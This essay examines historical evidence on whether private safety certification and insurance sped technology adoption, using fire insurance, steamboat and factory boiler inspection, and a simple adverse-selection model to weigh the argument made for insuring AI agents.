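# Historical evidence on whether private safety certification sped or slowed technology adoption

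## The claim that safety certification speeds adoption, and how history can test it

In private safety certification, a non-government body tests a product, a plant or a firm against a written standard and attests that it passed. Insurers, engineering societies and independent laboratories have done this since the nineteenth century, for steam boilers and later for electrical goods, and companies now offer it for artificial intelligence. Its usual purpose is to prevent injury, but advocates often claim that it also helps a new technology spread, because people buy products they can trust.

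The claim that certification makes a technology safer and the claim that it speeds adoption need separate evidence. Boiler inspection might halve the number of explosions without changing the number of boilers in use. A certificate might also persuade people to buy a machine that is no safer than before. The adoption claim, the safety-enables-adoption argument for short, has political weight because it counters the common complaint that safety requirements slow an industry down and, if correct, means the industry ought to want them.

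### Standards, certificates and mandates

A standard is a written set of requirements. *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese 2022) defines a standard as voluntary if it comes from a nongovernmental organization and does not bind anyone by itself. A code is a larger collection of such requirements, covering, for instance, all of a building's construction, and its drafters often hope that legislatures will adopt it. Buyers cannot learn from a standard or code alone whether a particular lamp or staircase complies, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, points out that they often cannot tell by looking.

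Checking is therefore a separate job. An inspector examines one boiler or one house at one moment. StandardsPortal defines a certifier as a third party who gives written assurance that a product, process, service or person conforms to specified requirements. A certificate often covers every unit of a design, not just the one tested. An insurer promises to pay for a loss, so it loses money directly if it misjudges a risk, whereas a certifier that passes a dangerous lamp mostly risks its reputation. Insurers may do their own inspections or ask for someone else's certificate. A legal mandate is a government order that forbids anyone to sell or use a product that doesn't meet the standard.

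A safety mark can become compulsory in practice long before any law requires it, because a manufacturer without one can lose its customers. If a manufacturer of light switches declines to have them tested, an insurer may charge more for a building that contains them, or refuse to cover it. A retailer who fears returns and lawsuits may decline to stock them, which makes them harder for contractors to find. If a switch starts a fire, lawyers can cite the standard as the measure of reasonable care, a use that Coglianese describes in tort law.

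The US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) dealt with a network of this sort. A private association writes the National Electrical Code, and certification laboratories, insurers, inspectors, contractors and distributors widely treated it as the measure of acceptable wiring, while many state and local governments routinely made it law. The law professor Robert Hamilton, whom Coglianese quotes, described standards that governments adopt in this way as "mandatory in fact though voluntary in origin". A model code has no legal standing until a legislature adopts it, as the International Code Council's *Why Choose the I Codes* notes, but more than 97 percent of the American cities, counties and states that adopt building and fire codes choose those of the three groups that formed the council. Where such a code requires "listed and labeled" equipment, third-party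 certification is the only way to comply, according to UL, which sells that certification.

Historical sales of a certified product are evidence about trust only if buyers could have bought an uncertified one instead.

### The argument and its premises

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells standards, audits and insurance for AI agents (software that acts with little human oversight). It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Two of its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, and Cristian Trout, a policy researcher who consults for it, make the historical case for the business in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They write that "Progress requires security" and argue that neither businesses nor the public will adopt technology they cannot trust. Their precedents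 are the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded when electricity brought new fire hazards, and the crash ratings that car insurers developed after 1959. They also offer nuclear power as a warning, arguing that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl killed its promise for a generation.

Kvist told the interviewer in the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* that security "creates confidence that drives adoption and funds progress", and that banks and hospitals will not deploy AI agents at scale without assurance and insurance. Goldman's article contains the strongest historical claim, that car insurers' crash tests "gave birth to the modern auto industry". Trout and colleagues are more careful in their essay. They credit the insurers' institute with contributing to a fall in deaths per mile, which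 is a result about safety rather than adoption, and they date its founding to after demand for cars had surged.

Others have since taken up the argument. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, again including Kvist and Dattani, describes insurance as "the enabler" of major developments from maritime trade to commercial nuclear power. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes the converse argument, that insurers' withdrawal could slow AI's progress and uptake. It proposes that governments license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI developers against safety requirements. The founders have a product to sell, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to examine the examples closely.

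The argument works only if buyers hold back because of distrust, rather than price, missing infrastructure or a product that does not yet do much. Kvist's evidence comes from Nat Friedman, an AIUC investor who ran GitHub when it launched the coding assistant Copilot. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman's customers were wary of Copilot's intellectual-property risks. That distrust was real, but according to Trout and colleagues, Microsoft remedied it by promising to cover copyright claims against its customers, and rivals matched the promise within months. The guarantee came from the seller, without testing by an outside body. A reader who replied to the Cosmos Institute interview also objected that hospitals already deploy such systems at scale and deal with the damage afterwards.

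The mark must also separate safe products from unsafe ones, at least roughly, and someone with power over the purchase has to act on it. That need not be the final buyer, since an insurer may insist on a wiring standard that the homeowner has never heard of. The gain in confidence must outweigh both the fees that end up in the price and the loss of useful products that fail to get a mark or never apply for one.

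The last premise is that without certification, accidents would turn courts and voters against the whole technology and set it back. If so, even when buyers already trust the technology, certification might reduce sales this year but increase them over twenty years. This premise is the hardest to test because it depends on accidents that did not happen.

Writing alone in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is much more guarded about insurers than in the joint essay. Insurance creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay. Insurers counter it by inspecting, pricing each customer's risk, attaching conditions to cover and funding research, but insurance reduces harm on balance only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout finds the most potential for this in catastrophes that reach beyond the product's users, and much less in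 product accidents and small risks, where market forces and legal liability already reward care. Faulty lamps and everyday electrical fires, the usual historical examples, seem closer to the cases where Trout finds less potential.

### Adverse selection and a worked example

The economic theory behind the argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. Buyers and sellers could then gain from trading every car, but buyers cannot see quality. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and a buyer can expect a car worth three quarters of p. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever p is, and no cars are sold.

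This is adverse selection. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, worse sellers are the most drawn to the market. They can also be the most drawn to a certifier's mark if the certifier cannot tell the difference either. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonest selling includes the honest business it prevents, and advocates of certification need this conclusion for their argument.

A simpler model, with the share of safe goods held fixed, shows when a mark recovers that business and when it gets in the way. Buyers value a safe unit of some product at v, and v runs evenly from 0 to 200 across the population. The price is 60. An unsafe unit is useless to its buyer and does 100 of damage on top. A share q of units is safe, and nobody can tell which. Without a mark, a buyer purchases if

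qv − (1 − q)100 ≥ 60.

Now suppose a certifier marks safe units without error, at a cost of c per unit, which sellers add to the price. A buyer faces no risk from a marked unit and will buy it if v ≥ 60 + c.

When half of all units are safe, the first condition requires v to be at least 220. No one values the product that highly, so nobody buys. With a mark costing 30, everyone who values the product at 90 or more buys, which is 55% of the population. When 90% of units are safe, the cutoff without a mark is about 78, so 61% of people already buy. A mark costing 10 raises that share to 65%, while one costing 30 lowers it to 55%.

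The break-even cost follows from setting the two cutoffs equal:

60 + c = (60 + 100(1 − q)) / q, which gives c = (1 − q)(60 + 100) / q.

The fraction (1 − q)/q is the number of unsafe units on the market for each safe one, and 160 is what a buyer loses on each unsafe unit, counting the price and the damage. A mark raises adoption if it costs less than the losses it prevents.

| Share of units that are safe | Buyers without a mark | Buyers if the mark costs 10 | Buyers if the mark costs 30 | Break-even cost |
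|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 65% | 55% | 160 (but nobody buys above 140) |
| 70% | 36% | 65% | 55% | 69 |
| 90% | 61% | 65% | 55% | 18 |
| 99% | 69% | 65% | 55% | 1.6 |

So the same certification mark at the same price can rescue one market and burden another. It can also rescue a technology while most makers are still bad at making it, then burden that technology once they have learned.

An expensive mark does little harm to adoption if buyers can still choose unmarked goods. Suppose 90% of units are safe, a mark costs 30, and marked goods sell at 90 beside unmarked goods at 60. The keenest buyer, with v at 200, gains 110 from either, and everyone else does better with the unmarked one, so nobody pays for the mark and adoption stays at 61%. Adoption falls to 55% only if retailers, insurers or a building code shut out unmarked goods, or if buyers start to take a missing mark as a sign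 of danger.

Real certifiers make mistakes. If, in the earlier market where half the units are safe, a mark costing 30 goes to every safe unit and to one unsafe unit in five, then one marked unit in six is unsafe. Buyers who know this will buy only if v is at least 128, and adoption reaches 36% instead of 55%. Buyers who believe the mark is perfect keep buying at the 55% rate, and some get hurt. Because misplaced confidence can keep adoption higher, at least until the injuries become known, a rise in adoption does not by itself show that a certifier is reliable. The opposite error, failing safe goods, keeps sound products off the market and leaves fewer units over which to spread the cost of testing.

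If the 100 of damage falls on a bystander, the buyer ignores it. With 90% of units safe, buyers purchase whenever 0.9v is at least 60, so 67% buy. A mark costing 10 would lower adoption to 65% but prevent every injury to third parties. If an unsafe unit still works perfectly well for its owner, 70% buy, and any mark that costs anything reduces sales. Certification may be well worth having in such a case because it prevents harm, but it would not increase sales.

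The cost c also differs from seller to seller. Suppose testing a design costs 100,000. To recover that, an incumbent (an established firm) that sells 10,000 units has to add 10 to its price, while a newcomer that sells 1,000 has to add 100. The test is then an entry barrier, an expense or rule that burdens newcomers more than incumbents. Some entry barriers involve no fee, as when the people writing a standard describe the product they already make. Akerlof anticipated some of this when he warned that the private institutions that arise to deal with hidden quality tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

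Economists disagree about how far the theory supports intervention. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons problems are general in markets where buyers cannot judge quality, but found that a minimum quality standard may or may not be desirable there. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, contends that Akerlof's model leaves out reputation and social norms, that online feedback increasingly informs buyers, and that regulation can entrench established businesses. Reputation seems likely to work best for inexpensive products that people buy often and whose faults show quickly, and less well for products such as boilers, which can explode after years of use.

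### Five questions to ask of each case

The model identifies what to look for in the history, though nobody recorded q or c for steamboats. Five questions cover most of it.

1. Was distrust the constraint? The sign would be people who had a use for the technology, could afford it, and stayed away out of fear. If sales were already climbing fast, a mark had little pent-up demand to release.
2. Who paid the certifier, and who bore the losses? A laboratory that lives on manufacturers' fees has some reason to pass them. An insurer pays for its own bad judgments, which ought to make it stricter, although critics whom Trout cites have documented insurers underpricing risk to win market share.
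3. Did the standard unify a market? Where every city has its own rules, a maker has to build several versions of one machine. A common standard lets it build one and sell it everywhere. Adoption may then rise because of uniformity, and a rule with no safety content might have done as much.
4. Whom did it exclude? Unsafe sellers are the intended answer. Small firms, newcomers and makers of unfamiliar designs are the ones to check for.
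5. What did adoption do against a comparison? The comparison might be a region without the standard, a similar product without a mark, or the trend before the standard arrived.

The last question is needed because a rise in adoption after certification is weak evidence that certification sped it up. Successful technologies spread for decades, so adoption rises after almost any event in the middle of that period. Suppose an appliance reaches 10%, 20% and then 30% of households in successive years, a safety mark appears, and the next two figures are 40% and 50%. Adoption rose every year after the mark, but at the same 10 percentage points a year as before, so the mark made no visible difference.

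Adoption can also cause certification. Insurers and manufacturers tend to organize a standard once a technology has spread far enough to produce regular fires and claims, and once there are enough sellers to pay for a laboratory. Over the same years, prices fall, incomes rise and engineers improve the product, often for reasons unrelated to certification. Testing the claim therefore requires some kind of comparison to estimate how much adoption would have occurred without certification. Likewise, a slump after a standard appears does not prove that the standard caused it.

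### Franklin's fire insurer

The questions can be applied to the oldest precedent on the founders' list, Franklin's Philadelphia Contributionship, which Trout and colleagues call America's first fire insurance mutual. By their account, Philadelphia in the 1700s had tightly packed wooden houses, and its population grew tenfold over the century. Owners could not judge their own fire risk and did not bear the full cost when a fire spread. They say the Contributionship encouraged brick construction, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment, and so enabled the city to grow safely.

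Some of the chronology needs correcting. Franklin founded a volunteer fire brigade, the Union Fire Company, in 1736. Its members first tried to set up an insurance fund among themselves but gave up in 1751 because they were too few to capitalize it, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*. The Philadelphia Contributionship, which had a wider membership, followed in 1752. Charleston had already had a mutual fire insurer in the 1730s, but a great fire ruined it in 1740. *Surveying the Present*, published by The Philadelphia Contributionship, explains that inspecting houses before insuring them began in London, where insurers employed surveyors from the 1690s on.

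The inspections were serious. The directors appointed two fellow directors, the master builders Joseph Fox and Samuel Rhoads, and paid them two shillings and sixpence for each survey, presumably out of the ten shillings that every applicant put down. The full board then discussed the report and set the rate. Owners of brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a door onto a railed roof paid the least, and owners of wooden houses with plastered wooden partitions paid the most. In 1768 the board told its clerk not to order a survey of any house outside the city until the owner had fitted iron rails and a trap door. The inspectors' incentives were about as good as they get in private inspection because, although the applicant covered the fee, the inspectors helped run the mutual that would have to pay for a fire.

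From 1769 the company also refused to insure wooden houses, and the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia credits that refusal with turning the city's builders toward brick. By 1781 it would not insure houses with shade trees either, because the trees could feed a fire and the fire engines of the day could not reach over them. Exclusion by one private insurer mattered less when the people excluded could start another, as subscribers who wanted to keep their trees did in 1784 by founding the Mutual Assurance Company, known as the Green Tree.

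The case is thin evidence about adoption, though. Nothing in either account suggests that fear of fire was keeping people from building or living in Philadelphia, and Trout and colleagues describe residents building faster than anyone could manage the danger. The company covered only houses within ten miles of the city, so it did not unify a wider market. No one compares Philadelphia's growth with that of a similar town that had no such insurer, and by the early nineteenth century the city also had a more reliable water supply and better fire engines. The Contributionship changed what Philadelphians built their houses from and probably made those houses less likely to burn, but its records do not show whether it led them to build more houses.

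## Steam power in Britain and on American rivers, 1825 to 1882

Steam power left better records than Philadelphia's houses did, and the fullest are for steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, which Americans called the western rivers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), gives estimates of how far people travelled on these boats and a new count of boiler explosions for every year from 1825 to 1860. Britain's factories have no series as good, but unlike the western rivers, they had a private association that inspected boilers for a fee.

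### Travel and explosions on the western rivers

The water in a working boiler is far hotter than its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. When a plate tears, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam at once. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), compared each cubic foot of water in a boiler at 60 pounds' pressure to a pound of gunpowder. Steamboats on America's western rivers used high-pressure engines because these suited a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skill.

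Most of the steamboats' boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The engine's main shaft drove the pump that supplied the boiler with water, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fires burning to have steam ready for departure, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the metal that the water no longer covered.

Travel grew quickly anyway, from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to about 2,000 million in 1852 and about 2,800 million in 1860, counting passengers and crew together.

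| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.080 | 0.60 |
| 1838 | 594 | 0.024 | 0.47 |
| 1845 | 1,031 | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 0.0079 | 0.12 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 0.0022 | 0.004 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.0022 | 0.04 |

There was no lasting fall in steamboat travel after the worst disasters, which suggests that fear did not keep many people off the boats for long. In 1830, the deadliest year per mile in the series, the explosion of the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, yet travel in 1831 was 43% higher than in 1829. The *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151, and travel rose by 19% the following year. The travel figures are estimates based partly on a directory of vessels rather than on ticket sales, so they could miss a drop of a few weeks, but they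 would show a lasting decline.

Some passengers may have been frightened and boarded for want of anything better. Langlois and colleagues think stagecoaches were considerably more dangerous, and they put the risk of dying in a steamboat explosion, mile for mile, in the same range as the risk of driving a car for most of the twentieth century. (Their count leaves out fires and sunken snags.)

Fear of boiler explosions influenced Congress more than it influenced steamboat customers. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor in 1824 and killed 13 people, a House bill called for an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers, the kind that most western boats used. The bill failed, but it shows that it was at least conceivable for accidents to turn voters against a whole technology, as advocates of certification warn.

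### The inspection acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress eventually chose government inspection. Although this is not private certification, it is a useful comparison because Congress tried two versions, first with inspectors paid through fees from owners and then with inspectors on salaries.

In 1838 the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which had district judges appoint inspectors to examine each steamboat's boilers every six months but prescribed no test. The owner paid each inspector $5 a visit and posted the resulting certificate publicly on board. These fees were the inspectors' only pay for the work, and Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court unless the owner could show otherwise, but victims brought few suits,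 partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Congress soon learned that the act had helped "in some degree" but had fallen far short, with 41 accidents on western waters in 1839 alone.

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stricter law for passenger steamers. Once a year inspectors tested each high-pressure boiler by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times the working pressure they would allow. For a new boiler of standard size, that working pressure was at most 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, checked that the pumps could feed the boiler while the boat stood still, and could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. A boat that failed inspection could not lawfully carry passengers.

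Inspectors now drew fixed salaries and lost their posts if they took any other reward. Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspection from the owners, but the statute still charged owners between $20 and $35 a year, depending on tonnage. Owners now paid a customs officer instead of the inspector, so an inspector gained nothing by being lenient.

The law took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. The rates in the table imply about sixteen explosions in 1852 and five in 1853. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter of the law claimed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. The 1852 figure must include deaths from causes other than boiler explosions, since Langlois and colleagues' rates imply about 240 explosion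 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

The explosion rate had already fallen by nine tenths between 1825 and 1852, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the law with some improvement that was coming anyway. To separate the two, Langlois and colleagues fitted this equation to the yearly figures:

ln(explosion rate) = constant − 0.176 × year + 1.747 × ln(age of fleet) + 4.129 × ln(crowding) − 1.049 × law

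Here "law" is 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853 on, and crowding is the average number of people on a boat. Because the left side is a logarithm, e raised to a coefficient gives the multiplier for a one-unit change. With the age of the fleet and crowding held fixed, the rate fell by about 16% a year (e^−0.176 is 0.84). The years under the 1852 law had about 65% fewer explosions than the trend predicts (e^−1.049 is 0.35) and about 83% fewer deaths (e^−1.755 is 0.17). A similar term for the 1838 act was never statistically significant, and the economists dropped it.

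These estimates rest on 36 yearly observations, only eight of them after the law, and some years had as few as two explosions. The reported t-statistic of −3.37 implies a 95% range from roughly a third fewer explosions to four fifths fewer. The timing is also uncertain. Langlois and colleagues still found a significant, though smaller, drop when they moved the supposed break to 1854 or 1856, but they found no significant drop with breaks in 1848 and 1850. Their projection of the pre-law pattern was more than four times the actual explosion rate for 1853 but only about 1.7 times the actual rate for 1860, so explosions would probably have continued to fall without the law, though later.

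Around 1850, boats were adopting the "doctor" pump, which fed the boiler even when the boat was docked, along with glass water gauges and boiler ends made of wrought iron instead of cast iron. Ownership was also passing from large groups of partners to single proprietors, who had more reason to supervise their crews. In the 1830s the federal government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up test boilers in a quarry, and in 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the results. Langlois and colleagues suspect that this research improved safety more than either act did.

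No one can say which part of the 1852 law was responsible for its effects. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes new safety devices, new procedures, a reform of the engineers' profession and a new federal bureaucracy, all introduced together. Langlois and colleagues give most credit to the pressure test. Marten, who worked on British land boilers, trusted such tests less. He knew of old boilers that had withstood twice their working pressure while dangerously corroded, and preferred to send a man inside to inspect them.

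The sudden fall in danger in 1853 is the most useful event in the series for studying adoption. If safety enables adoption and many people had been waiting for safer boats, travel should have jumped. It grew by 13% that year, after 14% the year before, and then by 2% in 1854. Travel more than doubled in the eight years before the law took effect and grew by 36% in the next eight. Railroads were taking traffic from the rivers by then, so the slowdown is poor evidence that inspection held steamboats back, but there is no sign that safer boats released waiting demand.

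Western boat owners wanted the inspection system changed, and Langlois and colleagues attribute this mostly to costs. Owners hoped the government would pay for inspection, and licensing would shift some of the expense of training onto engineers and stop rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified ones. The owners' support therefore may not mean that they expected the change to be good for trade.

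### The Manchester association

The British government did not inspect boilers on land during this period. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980), notes that Parliament had dealt with boilers on trains and passenger steamships by the early 1850s but let a factory owner put one almost anywhere, including under a workroom or a pavement. By one estimate, British makers built some 1,200 steam engines in the whole eighteenth century. By 1870 the country had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers.

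Recorded explosions in Britain killed 3 people in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. The early figures are certainly too low. Even so, deaths seem to have grown faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869, whereas on the American western rivers travel had grown faster than deaths. Steam power spread through British industry while deaths from explosions were rising.

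Workers and sometimes neighbors bore most of this harm, not the factory owners who bought the boilers. In one case, a boiler at a bobbin factory burst beside a school and crushed eight children to death. Injured workers could rarely win damages from an employer, and coroners' juries, which seldom included anyone who understood boilers, almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Buyers who are neither hurt nor made to pay damages have little reason to delay a purchase for fear of an accident.

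The causes were mostly ordinary. Marten was chief engineer of a company in the English Midlands that inspected and insured boilers, so he had an interest in showing that inspection worked, but his tallies are detailed. He counted 219 explosions in the United Kingdom between June 1866 and June 1870:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Plates worn out, corroded or burnt | 89 |
| Bad construction, defective fittings or lack of repair | 69 |
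| Too little water, scale or mud, or flues set too high | 28 |
| Excessive pressure, from overloaded safety valves or carelessness | 25 |
| Other or uncertain | 8 |

Regular visits from an engineer could catch corrosion and weak construction, but they had less effect on how boilers were run from day to day. Some men piled bricks on the safety valve to get more pressure, and one factory inspector found a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Marten believed periodic examination would have exposed nearly all the faults, while trade unions blamed misuse and wanted the state to examine the people who minded the boilers.

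William Fairbairn, a well-known engineer who often gave evidence at inquests, organized the first general inspection service for land boilers. In January 1855 he and a group of manufacturers founded the association that became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Any firm within 35 miles of the city could join for £2 and then 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. Inspectors visited regularly and wrote a report for the member, keeping a copy on file. According to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, members included cotton manufacturers, metal founders, saw mills and builders of locomotives. The association also promised to help members use less steam, so some firms may have joined to save coal.

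Fairbairn also openly aimed to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Lancashire mill owners resented the factory inspectors they already had, and Bartrip thinks they exaggerated the risk of getting more. The new private inspectors could only advise, and the rules left all responsibility for a boiler with its owner.

The association began with 271 members out of 635 steam users invited. Those who declined could keep using their boilers as before, so their choice is a fair test of demand for the service. Fairbairn later admitted that only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users ever enrolled. Some stayed out because membership didn't include insurance, which meant the association lost nothing if a boiler burst soon after passing inspection.

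The association's committee refused on principle to insure boilers, arguing that insurance would "induce a carelessness" that deserved punishment, an early statement of the moral hazard argument. A competitor, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, opened in Manchester in 1859 and sold inspection and insurance together, as Hartford Steam Boiler later did in the United States. It and similar firms took so much business from the association that in 1864 the association began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which Bartrip calls insurance in all but name.

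Putting the inspector's money at risk didn't always produce stricter inspection. Many owners took out a token policy, covering perhaps £100, as a cheap way to get their boilers inspected. With so little to lose, the insurer sometimes decided that a visit wasn't worth the expense. An insurer's incentive to be careful was also limited to the losses it covered, and policies left out most of the harm because the guarantee and the early insurance did not settle who would pay compensation for dead workers or passers-by.

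### Few boilers inspected, and none condemned

In 1870, fifteen years after the Manchester association opened, Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that independent bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers. That was at most a fifth of the country's boilers and perhaps only a tenth. Most owners bought and ran steam boilers without any private assurance, so the lack of it evidently did not stop them.

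The inspectors also could not shut down a dangerous boiler. Charles Thompson, the chairman of Hiller's company, told Parliament that when a boiler failed inspection, the company could only refuse to renew the policy, and that owners had kept using rejected boilers, sometimes with disastrous results. Many customers would not stop production for a full examination, so the company had to drop them or inspect only the outside of the boiler. The federal inspectors on the western rivers could keep a passenger boat off the water. That power, along with near-universal coverage, may explain much of the difference in results.

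Inspected boilers had good safety records. Hugh Mason, the association's president after Fairbairn, told the House of Commons in February 1882 that no employee of a member had ever died in a boiler explosion, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association* cites a report in *The Times* that only one of 44 explosions recorded in a year of the 1890s involved a member's boiler. That is impressive only if members owned much more than a fortieth of all boilers, and Grace's Guide does not give their share.

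Witnesses told the parliamentary committee of 1870 that the firms that paid for inspection tended to be careful ones that already kept their boilers in good order. This is the reverse of adverse selection, in which the worst sellers are the most eager to be certified. It is better for the certifier's reputation, but it makes the effect of inspection just as hard to measure, because these firms would have had fewer explosions anyway.

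Bartrip judges that private inspection was competent but "never effective in controlling explosions", because owners could decline it. He thinks it almost certainly delayed government action. Members of Parliament introduced bills for compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870, and both failed after the private companies opposed them. Hiller warned the government that a code of regulations would "most severely interfere with progressive improvements" in boilers. In 1871 a select committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, opposed compulsory inspection. It thought that preventable explosions were too rare to justify compulsion and that official inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility.

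If Hiller was right about regulation, the association may have helped steam spread by holding off state regulation. This effect would have come through politics rather than buyers' trust. Bartrip mentions no test of Hiller's claim, and the American experience offers it little support, since boiler design on the western rivers was improving before the 1852 law and explosions stayed rare after it.

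The UK Parliament finally passed the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, which the association had drafted. Owners had to report an explosion within 24 hours to the Board of Trade, the responsible government department, which could hold an inquiry and had to publish the findings. The Act did not require owners to have their boilers inspected. Mason said the aim was to persuade steam users that joining a voluntary association was in their interest, and the official form included a question about which society had last inspected or insured the boiler. One member, Mr Mac Iver, objected that nothing in the bill would make inspection worth an owner's while. The House rejected an amendment that would have required certificates for boiler attendants.

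### Why deaths fell after 1870

Deaths from boiler explosions had already fallen by the time the act passed. They averaged about 71 a year in the 1860s and about 29 a year from 1883 to 1885, although the number of boilers had risen sharply. Bartrip does not claim to know why. From 1865 makers began to replace wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger, and in the 1870s they took up drilled holes and machine riveting, which damaged the plates less than hand methods did. Managers and attendants probably became more skilled, and better medical care may have saved more of the injured.

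The law explains little of the early decline. Deaths were already below 50 a year in 1878 and 1879, before the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation and before the inquiries under the 1882 act.

Private inspection must have prevented some explosions, but its reach was limited. If a fifth of boilers were inspected, and inspection made them perfectly safe, it would have prevented about a fifth of the deaths, or fewer if their owners were already careful. Deaths actually fell by more than half. Coverage may have grown after 1870, and the Manchester association also helped people who never paid for inspection by investigating more than 1,000 explosions and publishing the causes. Marten thought that spreading such information would do more good than compulsion, and noted that makers had already given up several of the most dangerous designs.

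## American boiler insurance and the ASME code, 1866 to the 1930s

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866 and combined inspection with insurance from the start. Two years earlier, competition had pushed the Manchester association into guaranteeing the boilers it inspected. According to the company, now called HSB, its founders came from a discussion club of young businessmen who worked with steam. They reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, and that insurance would both persuade owners to accept inspection and guarantee its quality, since the inspector's employer would pay for damage from any defect he missed.

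### Inspection paid for by the premium

The company inspected boilers before insuring them. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report for February 1869, when its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. One inspector knocked a hole through a corroded plate by tapping it with a hammer. The company condemned four boilers and insured others only once they were in good repair. When one of the 2,500 boilers in its care ruptured in Providence, the company paid for the repair. It also complained in the report that state and city laws required only a water-pressure test, which overlooked corrosion, much as Marten had in England.

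The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected boilers before insuring them, which protected it from owners who wanted insurance because their boilers were in bad shape. In 1888 a firm near Pittsburgh agreed to take out a policy, and its boilers exploded on the Friday before the inspector was due. *The Locomotive*, the company's journal, reported in 1890 that the owners had sued Hartford for $10,000 anyway and lost.

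Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper that marked fifty years of the American business, put the cost of inspection at about half of all premium income. Fitch thought that an insurer who tried to save much on inspection would probably lose more in claims. The paper recommends this formula for the yearly premium in dollars:

premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10NM

N is the number of boilers, M is the amount of cover in thousands of dollars, and L adjusts for the district, because inspectors had farther to travel in the South and West. The $25 charge per boiler pays for inspection, commission and office costs, and the terms containing M pay for explosions. With no district charge, an owner of two boilers would pay $58.80 for $4,000 of cover and $270 for $100,000, with $50 going to inspection and overheads in both cases. Even a token policy therefore paid for the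 inspector's time under Fitch's formula, whereas some British insurers had skipped visits when an owner took out such a policy.

Hartford's incentive to be careful was still limited by the size of the policy. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 per boiler the proper average coverage, although a single bad explosion could destroy fifty times as much property and kill dozens of people. Employers then bought more coverage, partly because changes in state liability and workers' compensation laws had made deaths and injuries more expensive for them. Fitch no longer thought policies of several hundred thousand dollars unusual, and at that size the insurers who employed the inspectors had more to lose from an explosion.

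### Defects found and explosions prevented

In 1915 Hartford's inspectors reported 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. Scale and sediment made up 39% of all defects, and defective tubes and flues made up 30% of the dangerous ones. Fitch's figures for the ten years from 1906 total almost 1.7 million defects, somewhat more than 10% of them dangerous.

These are large numbers, and some of the repairs must have prevented explosions, but the counts don't show how many. The dangerous share rose from 9.6% in 1906 to 12.3% in 1915. Boilers may have been getting worse or working at higher pressures, or the inspectors may have become stricter.

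A dangerous defect also usually took longer than a year to cause an explosion, if it ever did. In 1889 Hartford found 8,420 dangerous defects and condemned 478 boilers. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), estimates that about 100,000 boilers were then in service in the United States. Hartford's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers, nearly a tenth of that number, in November alone. The boilers they never saw presumably had thousands more dangerous defects, yet Hartford counted only 180 explosions nationwide that year, among insured and uninsured boilers. It relied largely on newspapers and must have missed some explosions, but not thousands.

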